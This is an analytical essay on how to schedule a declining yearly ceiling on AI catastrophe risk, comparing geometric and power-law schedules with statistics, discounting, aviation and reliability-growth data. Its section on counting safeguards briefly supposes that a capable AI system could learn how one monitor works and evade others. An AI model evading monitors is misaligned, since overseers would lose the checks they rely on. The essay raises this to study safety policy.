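Similar choices arise with confidence sequences, which are ranges for an unknown average that must hold at every moment as data accumulate. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) divides time into epochs, each longer than the last by a constant factor, and gives each epoch part of the allowance. A higher exponent gives the early epochs more of the allowance, which makes the early ranges narrower and the later ones wider. The paper's example uses an exponent of 1.4, which gives the first epoch 32 percent. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) uses the same exponent. *Time-Uniform Confidence Spheres for Means of Random Vectors* (2023) uses 2 for convenience, which gives the first epoch 61 percent, and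 *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) uses 1.1, which gives it 9.4 percent. These exponents apply to epochs, so copying them into a yearly rule would be misleading. When each epoch is twice as long as the last, an exponent of 1.4 per epoch means that the allowance per observation falls roughly as 1/(t × (log t)^1.4), barely faster than a hyperbolic sequence.

The statistical case for slow decline assumes that an allowance is about as useful late in the series as early on. For AI, a larger allowance may be most useful in the first years, when developers know least about how to make their systems safe. Tian and Ramdas consider the corresponding statistical case, in which the strength and frequency of real effects change over time, and find that under reasonable conditions the best sequence follows those changes. Their results support power laws as a sensible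 default when the length of the series is unknown, but don't determine an exponent for AI risk.

### Error allowances for self-improving AI

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply these sequences to AI systems that modify themselves. They propose that a system install a change only if fresh tests show an improvement, and they limit the chance of ever installing a change that isn't an improvement to δ. Attempt k receives an allowance of δ/(k(k + 1)). This is schedule P's formula with a = 1, so half the total goes to the first attempt. They also permit a hyperbolic division, but only if the maximum number of attempts is declared in advance, which keeps the sum finite.

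Shrinking allowances make real improvements harder to approve. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a test limited to 512 observations detects a modest improvement 28.7 percent of the time at an allowance of 0.05. At the tenth attempt the allowance is 0.05/110, and the test detects the same improvement only 4.6 percent of the time. Part of this loss comes from the test's inefficiency, but even the best possible test would detect the improvement only 14.6 percent of the time with that many observations.

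More evidence can compensate for the smaller allowances on later attempts, and a power law requires less of it than repeated halving does. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sample size that is large enough for a simple test. Suppose the total allowance is 0.05 and the test should approve a real improvement of a given size 80 percent of the time. Both schedules allow 0.025 on the first attempt. By the fiftieth attempt, the sample size given by the formula is about twice as large as on the first under δ/(k(k + 1)), and 5.4 times as large under halving.

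*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result for gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the gate examines, the chance of accepting a safe change is at most a constant times a power of the chance of accepting an unsafe one. Reducing the chance of accepting an unsafe change along a power law with exponent above 1 therefore forces down the chance of accepting a safe one too. Under the theorem's conditions, the expected number of safe changes the gate ever accepts is finite. Faster declines, including geometric ones, have the same effect.

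The theorem does not cover the slower sequence 1/(n × (log n)²), but Scrivens calculates that the practical limits are still severe. Over a million steps, with a total allowance of one expected false acceptance, a classifier could accept at most about 87 good changes, while a method that proves changes safe could accept about 500,000. Wu and colleagues find a similar limit when the strength of the evidence from each attempt is bounded, and note that increasing the evidence over time may avoid it. Their guarantee concerns changes that fail to improve a chosen score, and they state that it does not limit catastrophic losses.

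### Errors in adding up the ceilings

A spreadsheet sum has to stop at some year, and the ceilings after that year can add a lot to the lifetime total. Suppose a drafter sums 100 years of a schedule with p = 1.1 and no offset, and chooses K so that the sum is 0.01. The true lifetime total is 0.0247, about two and a half times the limit. If the drafter sums 10,000 years instead, the true total is still 60 percent too high. With schedule P's shape, stopping after 100 years would cause an error of only 9 percent.

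Adding an estimate of the missing part fixes this. The ceilings after year n add up to less than K/((p − 1)(n + s)^(p−1)) and more than the same expression with n + 1 in place of n. With p = 1.1, K = 1 and no offset, the ceilings after year 100 add up to between 6.303 and 6.310, which is precise enough for a rule about AI risk.

A worse error is to assume that a hyperbolic schedule has a finite total because its ceilings become tiny. The schedule c_t = 0.001/t permits a hazard of only one in a million in year 1,000, but its ceilings add up to infinity. A spreadsheet of reasonable length wouldn't reveal this, because the sum is only 0.0052 after a century and 0.0075 after a millennium, and it doesn't exceed 0.01 until year 12,367.

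With an offset, the overrun comes much sooner. The hyperbolic schedule c_t = 0.009/(t + 8) also starts at 0.001, and its next two ceilings, 0.0009 and 0.000818, nearly match schedule G's 0.0009 and 0.00081. Yet the hyperbolic ceilings add up to more than the lifetime total of 0.01 by year 18, and to 0.023 after a century. The first few ceilings cannot show whether the total is finite, so a drafter has to check the formula.

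## How much risk each schedule allows early and late

Schedules G and P have the same lifetime total, 0.01, and the same first-year ceiling, 0.001. Any comparison of the two kinds of schedule requires equal totals, but the equal first year is a choice, and other choices can change which schedule allows more risk early. Once a drafter fixes the total, a geometric schedule still has one free setting, its yearly cut, and a power law has two, its exponent and offset, so the drafter can make either kind start higher. A fair comparison therefore has to hold a second quantity equal, such as the first-year ceiling, the date by which half the total is used, or the share that remains after a century.

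Economists have the same problem when they compare ways of discounting, which means giving benefits less weight the later they arrive. Exponential discounting cuts the weight by the same percentage every year, while hyperbolic discounting cuts it by a larger percentage at first and a smaller one later. Caliendo and Findley argue in *Discount functions and self-control problems* (2014) that some or all of the differences in behavior that people attribute to the shape of the curve may come from comparing a more impatient person with a less impatient one.

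Strulik (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*, removes that difference by choosing curves that give an endless constant stream of benefits the same present value. Both curves start at 1, so, like G and P, they share a starting point and a total. Strulik applies them to a renewable resource such as a fishery. If the constant discount rate is above the resource's maximum growth rate, the best plan under exponential discounting is to run the stock down towards extinction. The hyperbolic rate starts even higher, but it eventually drops below that growth rate, and the stock settles at the level that gives the largest sustainable harvest. This shows that the early part of a curve can be a poor guide to its long-run effects, but it doesn't show that a power law is the better risk ceiling, because these curves are weights on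 welfare.

### Equal first year

The table compares G and P. Ceilings are in millionths, so 1,000 means a hazard of 0.001 in that year. The last two columns give the share of the lifetime total that each schedule has allotted by the end of the year.

| Year | G: ceiling | P: ceiling | G: allotted so far | P: allotted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 900 | 818 | 19% | 18% |
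| 5 | 656 | 495 | 41% | 36% |
| 10 | 387 | 263 | 65% | 53% |
| 20 | 135 | 111 | 88% | 69% |
| 25 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 93% | 74% |
| 50 | 5.7 | 26.3 | 99.5% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 99.997% | 92% |

G has the higher ceiling from year 2 to year 24. The difference is largest in years 10 and 11, when G permits 47 percent more risk than P. From year 25 on, P's ceiling is higher, at 4.6 times G's in year 50 and about 260 times in year 100.

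After year 1, G's cumulative share of the total is always larger than P's, and the gap peaks at 19 percentage points at the end of year 24. The geometric schedule is therefore more front-loaded when both schedules start at the same ceiling. P makes the larger cut in year 2, which leaves more of the same total for later years.

### Equal date for half the total

Schedule P reaches half its total at the end of year 9, and schedule G reaches half during year 7. A geometric schedule whose ceiling halves every nine years would also reach half at the end of year 9. Its ceiling falls by 7.4 percent a year, so its first year receives 7.4 percent of the total.

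| Year | 7.4% schedule: ceiling | P: ceiling | 7.4% schedule: allotted so far | P: allotted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 741 | 1,000 | 7% | 10% |
| 3 | 635 | 682 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 588 | 577 | 27% | 31% |
| 9 | 400 | 294 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 172 | 111 | 79% | 69% |
| 39 | 39.7 | 39.9 | 95% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 99.95% | 92% |

The power-law schedule, P, has a higher ceiling than the geometric one in years 1 to 3, a lower ceiling in years 4 to 38, and a higher one again from year 39. At the end of each of the first eight years, P has allotted modestly more of the lifetime total than the geometric schedule has.

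P looks much more front-loaded next to a geometric schedule that has the same share of its total left after a century. P has 8.3 percent left at that point. To keep that much, a geometric schedule can cut its ceiling by only 2.5 percent a year, so it allows only 2.5 percent of the total in year 1, a quarter of what P allows.

### A power law without an offset

The contrast is greatest when the power law has an exponent of 2 and no offset. That schedule allots 61 percent of the lifetime total to year 1 and 89 percent to the first five years, compared with 10 percent and 41 percent under G.

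After the first year, the power law's ceiling drops quickly. It is below G's from year 3 to year 62 and above it from year 63 on. By the end of year 40, G has allowed more risk in total. After a century, the power law has 0.6 percent of its lifetime total left, while G has 0.003 percent. The power law therefore allows far more risk than G both in the first year and after year 100.

These patterns follow from the shapes of the two curves. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, a geometric schedule is a straight line, because it falls by the same factor every year. A power law is a curve that keeps getting flatter. Such a curve can cross a straight line at most twice, so the power law can be higher at first, lower in the middle and higher for good after that. The power law is front-loaded if it starts higher and this first stretch contains enough of the risk. Setting the first years equal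 removes that stretch, because the power law then falls below the geometric schedule immediately after year 1. The power law always ends up higher, however fast it falls, because every geometric schedule eventually falls faster.

### Where the long tail comes from

Schedule P is also an exact average of geometric schedules. Suppose the members of a committee accept the same lifetime total but disagree about the yearly cut. Each proposes a geometric schedule, which multiplies the ceiling by a fixed factor q every year, and the committee averages the proposed ceilings year by year. If the share of members whose q is below x is x^9 for every x between 0 and 1, the average proposed cut is 10 percent and the median is 7.4 percent. A member's schedule leaves q^t of the total after t years. The average of q^t over the committee is 9/(t + 9), which is the share that P leaves.

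Averaging the committee members' proposed cuts would therefore give schedule G, while averaging their proposed ceilings would give schedule P. The 7.4 percent schedule is the median member's proposal. Members who want steep cuts allow most of their risk in the first years, so they have little influence on later ceilings. By year 100, most of the remaining budget comes from members who wanted very small cuts.

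The same thing happens with discount rates. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) shows that averaging exponential discount curves over an exponential distribution of rates produces a hyperbolic curve, and Strulik describes a similar result for experts who disagree about the right constant rate. A power law is therefore a natural compromise for a group that agrees on the total lifetime risk but disagrees about how fast the ceiling should fall.

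### Who lives with the risk

The next table divides each lifetime total by period. With H = 0.01, each percentage point is about a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe.

| Years | G | P | 7.4% schedule | Exponent 2, no offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 65% | 53% | 54% | 94% |
| 11–20 | 23% | 16% | 25% | 2.8% |
| 21–50 | 12% | 16% | 19% | 1.8% |
| 51–100 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| After 100 | 0.003% | 8.3% | 0.05% | 0.6% |

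Suppose the actual hazard equals the ceiling every year. A child born at the start of the schedule who would otherwise live for 80 years faces about a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe under G and 1 in 112 under P. For someone born 50 years later, assuming the world has survived until then, the chance is about 1 in 19,000 under G and 1 in 1,100 under P. For someone born a century after the start, it is about 1 in 3.8 million under G and 1 in 2,900 under P. Compared with G, P shifts risk from people alive today to their descendants.

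That description leaves out that an early catastrophe would also take everything from the people who would have lived later. The chance that humanity gets through the first hundred years is 99.01 percent under G and 99.09 percent under P, and the chance of reaching any given date is never lower under P. The description also leaves out that a ceiling restricts the people it protects. Under G, everyone after year 100 has to share a remaining risk budget of 0.00000027. If AI is very safe by then, they lose nothing under this limit. If some valuable use of AI still carries risk, they may have to give it up, although their ancestors could take thousands of times as much risk in a single year.

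### Dividing a fixed total between generations

If the future has no end, a schedule with a finite total can't give every year an equal share, so it has to allow more risk in some years than in others. *Optimal Population in a Finite Horizon* (2016) finds that in a model where every generation counts equally, each generation's share shrinks to zero as the number of generations grows.

The degree of favoritism corresponds to a discount rate. In the simplest model in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (2024), the first generation should consume a fraction 1 − β of the available resources, where β is the weight each generation gets relative to the one before. The geometric schedule has the same formula, with q in place of β. If the benefit of a ceiling grows with the logarithm of its size, the best division of H gives each year a share in proportion to its weight, so G is the right schedule for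 a planner who gives each year 10 percent less weight than the year before. This discount is steep, since year 50 gets about half a percent of the weight of year 1.

*Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* asks why people living 200 years from now should be treated better than those living 300 years from now. The ceiling in year 200 is about 38,000 times as high as in year 300 under schedule G, and 2.2 times as high under P. If fairness depends on the size of the allowance, P is much fairer between distant generations, though it still favors the earlier one.

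The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains the court's order on a related question about carbon dioxide. The Act set annual emission limits up to 2030 that would have largely used up the national budget an expert council had calculated from the Paris temperature target. The court objected that the Act said too little about reductions after 2030 and so pushed heavy burdens onto people who were still young. It held that one generation may not use large parts of the budget and make only a small part of the effort if its successors are then left with drastic cuts. The court didn't find the limits up to 2030 unconstitutional in themselves, partly because the size of the budget was uncertain.

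The court's test, as quoted by the law firm Rechtsanwälte Günther, is whether early consumption would leave no time for developments that soften the later loss of freedom. The court did not require equal shares, so using 65 percent of a risk budget in a decade could be acceptable if that decade also produced the means to stay within the remaining 35 percent. G and P both specify every later ceiling, which the German law failed to do.

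Carbon is an imperfect analogy because emitters keep most of the benefit while much of the damage falls on later people. An AI catastrophe in year 5 would harm AI developers along with everyone else alive. This gives the early generation a stronger reason to be careful than carbon emitters have, though only out of self-interest.

It is also unclear whether past use should count. In an article on sharing out carbon emissions, Hanton imagines a family dividing a cake that is too small for everyone. Some say the children should come first because they have never tasted it, and others say that past helpings are irrelevant. The first view would favor a reserve for future people, who have had none of the benefits of taking AI risk. This argument is limited, though, because future people may not want those benefits.

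A rule can even allow more risk later than now. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2008) set a radiation limit for a nuclear waste repository of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year from then until a million years after disposal. Vandenbosch and Vandenbosch object that this breaks the principle of equity between generations. The agency replied that equity doesn't require the same standard at all times, since the basis for judgment differs over such long periods. G and P avoid this objection because their ceilings never rise, though a larger reserve under P still means more risk for the people who use it.

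### The case for allotting risk early

The main argument for early risk is that people alive now could gain a great deal from advanced AI but have limited time to wait for it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if its chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

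In a world of 8 billion people, a first-year ceiling of 0.001 allows an expected loss of 8 million lives. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent most ordinary deaths, and only existing people count, a year of delay would lead to several times as many deaths as the ceiling allows. On those assumptions, even the lifetime total of 0.01 is too strict. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that accepting a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to accept even more.

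The best reply is that future people count too. Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* deliberately leaves them out, and notes that including them can make very long delays worthwhile if the delays lower existential risk. In the online discussion of the paper, the defense of this approach is that it may be one part of a more plausible view without being the right view all things considered. Even if only existing people count, they may care what happens to their children and grandchildren.

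*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a far stricter limit by modeling a benevolent planner who discounts the future by 3 percent a year. Even if AI raised economic growth to 30 percent a year, the planner would accept a one-off, immediate extinction risk only below 0.28 percent. G and P both allot more than that within four years, and the power law without an offset allots twice that limit in year 1. The gap between 0.28 percent and 97 percent comes from the two models' different assumptions about what is valuable, so better forecasts of AI risk would not close it.

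A second argument is that some risk comes with the transition to advanced AI, whenever it happens. According to Gan, slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless people use the time to make the stronger models safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the danger ends once the transition is complete, for example because an AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. If that is right, there is no use in reserving some of the allowed risk for the distant future.

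This is a reason to place the allowance at the transition, which may not come in year 1. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, three quarters of the hazard of an 18-month takeoff comes in the last three months. If takeoff began with the schedule, those months would fall in year 2. By the end of that year, G has allotted 19 percent of the total and P 18 percent, so the choice between them would hardly matter. If the transition came in years 10 and 11 instead, G would allow 7.4 percent of the total during those years and P 5.0 percent. The power law without an offset would allow only 1.1 percent, because it would have assigned most of its total to the quiet years before the transition.

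None of these schedules could accommodate the transition in the scenario, because its cumulative hazard of 1.39 is 139 times the lifetime total. Developers would first have to make the transition far safer, and moving the allowance forward by a few years can't replace that work.

### The case for keeping a reserve

In 50 years, a new kind of AI system might bring a second dangerous transition. A society that had already allotted nearly all its risk budget would have to forgo the technology or break its own limit. The remaining budget could cover another year as risky as the first until the end of year 21 under G and year 81 under P. Under both schedules, the annual ceiling would be far too low to allow that much risk in one year, so the society would have to reschedule the remaining budget. In year 50, only P would leave enough to do this.

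Toby Ord gives reasons to think that later generations may not need a large reserve in the risk budget. In the passages that *What is existential security* quotes, he argues that research and better institutions can lower risk in many later periods at once. Humanity may also have only a limited number of new dangers left to create, especially if technology eventually reaches a ceiling.

A classic argument about natural resources supports this reply. The economist John Hartwick's *Intergenerational equity and the investing of rents from exhaustible resources* argues that a generation that uses up minerals its descendants might have wanted can compensate them by investing the proceeds in machines. Similarly, people who use most of a risk budget early could leave behind safety knowledge that makes a low ceiling easy to meet. In Hartwick's model, however, production always requires some minerals.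 If advanced AI always carries some risk, safety knowledge can make the remaining budget last longer but can't replace it. The compensation also depends on the early generation making the investment, which neither schedule requires.

P builds its reserve mostly by setting lower ceilings than G in the first quarter-century. In year 10 its ceiling is 263 millionths instead of 387, about a third lower. How much people lose by this depends on how quickly safety work can reduce the real hazard. If developers could operate at 263 in year 10 with little extra effort, people in that decade would give up little. But if developers could manage only 387, they would have to hold back systems that G would have allowed, to keep a reserve for dangers that may never arise.

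## The yearly reduction each schedule demands, and whether safety work can deliver it

Schedule G cuts the ceiling by 10 percent every year forever. Schedule P starts with larger cuts that gradually shrink. Dividing each of P's ceilings by the one before gives

c_(t+1)/c_t = (t + 8)/(t + 10) = 1 − 2/(t + 10)

so the cut after year t is 2/(t + 10).

| Cut after year | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
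|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| P | 18% | 13% | 10% | 6.7% | 5% | 3.3% | 2% |

P's first nine cuts are larger than G's, the tenth cut (from year 10 to year 11) is the same in both, and G's cuts are larger after that. G's ceiling therefore exceeds P's by the most in years 10 and 11.

G's ceiling halves every 6.6 years. P's first halving takes 3.9 years, and the next four take 5.6, 7.9, 11.1 and 15.7 years. Each takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, because P's ceiling is almost exactly proportional to 1/(t + 8.5)² and so halves each time t + 8.5 grows by a factor of √2.

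In a power-law schedule with exponent p, the yearly cut after t years is about p/t once t is much larger than the offset. The lifetime total is finite only if p is above 1, so the yearly cut must still be more than about 1 percent after a century and more than about 0.1 percent after a millennium.

### Counting safeguards

Counting safeguards gives a better idea of the work involved than percentages do. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a dangerous event gets past several safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, independently of the others. Every additional safeguard then divides the hazard by ten. The table shows the years by which developers need further safeguards if the underlying danger stays the same and the year 1 safeguards hold the hazard to a tenth of the opening ceiling.

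| Further safeguard | Needed under G by | Needed under P by |
|---|---|---|
| First | year 23 | year 22 |
| Second | year 45 | year 87 |
| Third | year 67 | year 292 |
| Fourth | year 89 | year 941 |

Under the geometric schedule, developers need a new safeguard about every 22 years. Under the power-law schedule, the successive waits for a new safeguard are about 20, 65, 205 and 650 years. Over the first thousand years, the geometric schedule requires 45 further safeguards, compared with four for the power-law schedule.

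*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that an entity could have a chance of lasting forever with similarly little growth in protection. In the paper's model, an entity keeps N copies of itself in separate places and replaces any that are lost. If each copy has probability µ of being destroyed in a given period, the chance of losing all N in that period is µ^N. If the entity adds one copy every period, these chances form a geometric series, which has a finite sum.

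Much slower growth is also enough. If the number of copies is the logarithm of time to base a, the chance of losing them all follows a power law, with an exponent above 1 whenever a is below 1/µ. With µ equal to one in ten, the entity has to add a copy each time its age grows by some factor smaller than ten. If it waits for its age to grow tenfold, the risk is hyperbolic and the sum is infinite. P requires a new safeguard each time t + 8.5 grows by a factor of 3.2, well below the limit of ten.

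The argument is weakest in assuming that the copies fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong show that partial correlation need not matter much. If half the copies always survive or fail together and the rest are independent, the entity needs about twice as many copies, and logarithmic growth in their number is still enough. But indefinite survival is impossible if a risk shared by all the copies never falls towards zero. They expect such shared risks to dominate in practice, including errors in the system that detects and replaces lost copies.

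AI safeguards could easily share a weakness. Two monitoring models trained on similar data may overlook the same warning sign, and a capable AI system that learns how one monitor works may be able to evade others. Suppose a shared weakness leaves a hazard of one in a million per year, a thousandth of the opening ceiling, however many safeguards developers add. G's ceiling falls below that hazard in year 67 and P's in year 292, so developers would have much more time under P to find and remove the weakness, but they would eventually have to remove it under either schedule.

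### The record of air travel

Commercial aviation has a long safety record to compare with the two schedules. Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Jan Reig Torra measured the risk of death per passenger boarding worldwide. The table uses their figures as reported in the MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Its last two columns show how much G and P would lower a ceiling over the same intervals, counting the middle of the first decade as year 1.

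| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Risk divided by | G's ceiling divided by | P's ceiling divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | | | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
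| Whole record | | 39 | 149 | 36 |

Barnett puts the decline in aviation risk at about 7 percent a year. Fortune (2025) notes that the pace did not slow over the decades, even though each improvement started from a lower risk. Aviation risk therefore fell roughly geometrically, but more slowly than under schedule G. Schedule P would require about the same total improvement as aviation achieved, with far more of it in the first decade.

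Aviation shows that roughly constant percentage cuts in risk can continue for half a century. A drafter who relied on cuts of 7 percent a year would have to set the opening ceiling at 0.0007 instead of 0.001 to keep the lifetime total at 0.01.

The comparison favors AI in some ways. Barnett and Reig Torra measure risk per boarding, while a catastrophic risk ceiling applies to all AI activity in a year. If boardings grew by 5 percent a year, a 7 percent cut in the risk of each one would lower expected deaths by only about 2 percent. Investigators have also learned from crashes, whereas nobody could use an unrecoverable AI catastrophe to make the next system safer. Good practice also spreads unevenly. In 2018–2022, the risk per boarding in the least safe group of countries was 36.5 times that in the safest group.

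### Failure rates under testing

Engineers improve a new machine by testing it until it fails, finding the cause and changing the design. In 1962, J. T. Duane of General Electric noticed that the average failure rate of five types of system, including aircraft generators and a jet engine, fell in proportion to T^(−α). Here T is the total test time, and the average failure rate is the number of failures so far divided by T. In the 1970s, Larry Crow built the US Army a statistical model that follows the same pattern.

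The exponent α is usually far below 1. The British *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.6, with most values between 0.35 and 0.5. A value of 0.6 represents a vigorous testing program with fast fixes. In Duane's model, the current failure rate falls with the same exponent as the average, so when α is below 1, the total number of failures grows without limit as testing continues. With α = 0.4, ten times as much testing produces about four times as many failures in total, and lowering the current failure rate tenfold takes 316 times as much testing.

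Exponents are low partly because of how engineers measure them. Jones points out in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* that the average failure rate can't fall faster than 1/T, because past failures stay in the count even if the machine never fails again. A measured exponent near 1 could therefore hide a much faster improvement, but an exponent of 0.4 can't be explained this way and is evidence of slow progress.

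Jones, a NASA engineer, examined 14 data sets, mostly from military handbooks, and found that in most of them the failure rate instead settled at a roughly constant level after a burst of early failures. In the ten data sets that showed improvement, the average failure rate at the end was between 2.4 and 53 percent of its initial value, with a mean of 17 percent. In the other four, it rose to between two and five times its initial value.

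A constant remainder is worse than a slow power law, because any declining schedule with a finite total eventually falls below it. If the hazard from AI started at the opening ceiling, stayed within the schedule at first and then leveled off at 17 percent of its initial value, it would exceed P's ceiling in year 15 and G's in year 18. Jones's tests were too short to show that the remainder would have been permanent, though. According to the British manual, leveling off often doesn't happen for several thousand hours, if it happens at all.

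Incomplete repairs can produce such a floor. According to the US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-189C* (2011), a handbook on reliability growth, a fix removes on average about 70 percent of the failure rate caused by the fault it targets, with a historical range of 55 to 85 percent. If engineers plan to fix faults responsible for 95 percent of the initial failure rate, and their fixes are of average quality, they can remove at most 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5 percent, of that rate. To remove more of the remaining third, they need better fixes or a better design. AI developers who patch one dangerous behavior at a time could meet the same limit, and might need to train models differently to get past it.

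### Why failures in software fade slowly

Theory helps explain why an exponent near 1 is common in software. A fault that causes failures at rate λ survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt), so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate after that time. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e × t). A program that starts with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(e × t).

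Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, restate this limit from their earlier work. It holds if programmers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, removing one fault doesn't affect the others and people keep using the program in the same way. For a mix of frequent and rare faults typical of complex software, they derive a limit two or three times lower, but it still falls only as 1/t.

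A program can do better than these limits, but *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) argues that large programs stay close to a 1/t decline for a very long time, and cites measurements of IBM mainframe operating systems that show this pattern. The chance that any one fault survives falls geometrically, but testing removes the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are increasingly rare and hard to find. Averaging geometric schedules produces a power law for the same reason. Under a 1/t decline, software needs at least about 10,000 hours of testing to average 10,000 hours between failures.

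Schedule P requires a power law with an exponent of 2, but none of these records clearly shows one with an exponent above 1. The hardware exponents are mostly below 0.6, and the software pattern is hyperbolic, which means an exponent of 1. If AI hazard followed either pattern indefinitely, as a function of calendar time, its total would be infinite.

However, the software pattern must eventually end if the number of faults is finite. If programmers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, N faults can cause at most N failures. Suppose a new kind of AI system has N dangerous faults, and the first failure from each has a probability m of being a catastrophe. The cumulative hazard over all time is then at most N × m. With 100 faults, a lifetime total of 0.01 requires m to be no more than 1 in 10,000, so developers would have to discover almost every fault through tests or minor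 incidents. Each new generation of models may also add faults, which would use up more of the same lifetime total.

### Testing time and calendar time

These power laws describe improvement per hour of testing, but the ceilings fall each calendar year. If developers test more each year, the hazard can fall faster than the exponents alone imply. The table shows how much the cumulative amount of testing would have to grow in a year to achieve each cut.

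| Exponent of improvement with testing | G, every year | P, after year 1 | P, after year 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 22% | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |

AI developers might sustain growth like this for some time. Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Testing that grew as fast would easily satisfy either schedule. But more computing power also means more use of AI and stronger models. If yearly use grew as fast as total testing and the exponent were below 1, the yearly hazard would rise.

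Over long periods, the power-law schedule (P) has an advantage over the geometric schedule (G) because the growth rate it requires in testing keeps falling. G requires testing to grow exponentially forever, which is impossible with finite resources unless testing becomes more effective.

### How productive AI safety research might be

Safety research is far more productive in Gan's scenario than in any of these records. When a lab gives it the usual 5 percent of computing power, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, more than aviation achieved in an average year. If the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, halving later hazard takes 2.9 months. Twenty times the computing power makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half the learning at the usual share needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns.

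The hazard at full speed still rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over the 18-month takeoff, because rising capability multiplies it by about 1,200 while safety research divides it by only 4.7. For the hazard to end at its starting level, research at the usual share would have to be 4.6 times as productive as Gan assumes. The further yearly reduction of 10 or 18 percent that G or P requires would add little to that.

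The current model's state hazard would remain even during a pause, and in Gan's scenario it begins at 0.00235 a month. If the lab paused at the start and devoted all its computing power to safety, the hazard would fall by about 21 percent a month. Over an unlimited pause it would add up to 0.01, the whole lifetime total in the running example. About 94 percent of that risk would come in the first year, and this amount is more than nine times the opening ceiling of either schedule. Developers would therefore need to have done much of the safety work before the takeoff began.

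Gan fitted these figures to the AI Futures Project's judgments and says they are not estimates. The 8.3 percent is the value at which a year-long pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan also cites much lower forecasts, including medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. But even a 5 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.051, five times the lifetime total.

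It is also unclear whether safety research can deliver its largest gains early, as P requires. If each month of research is equally productive and the knowledge stays useful, the best time to begin a one-year pause in Gan's scenario is at the start, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If research instead becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to begin is month 9.2. The AI Futures Project expects time late in the takeoff to be more valuable, partly because smarter AI systems can help with alignment. If this is right, P requires the steepest cuts in risk early, when developers are least able to make them.

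### What the forecasts imply per year

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives two sets of probabilities for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. In a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The median forecasts of four leading AI models in September for the same years were 0.47, 6 and 12.3 percent.

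Each entry in the table is an average hazard in millionths per year. It is the difference in cumulative hazard between successive dates, calculated from these probabilities, divided by the number of years between them. 2027 is year 1 of both schedules.

| Period | Experts | AI models | G's ceiling | P's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the end of 2030 | 660 | 1,100 | 860 | 770 |
| 2031–2050 | 860 | 2,860 | 290 | 210 |
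| 2051–2100 | 620 | 1,390 | 16 | 33 |

The experts' forecasts imply a nearly constant hazard. Until 2030 it is below both ceilings on average. From 2030 to 2050 it is about three times G's average ceiling and four times P's, and after 2050 it is 39 times G's and 19 times P's. The forecasts assume whatever policies the experts expect, so they do not show that the ceilings are unachievable. But nothing in them suggests that the hazard will decline as either schedule requires without a much greater effort.

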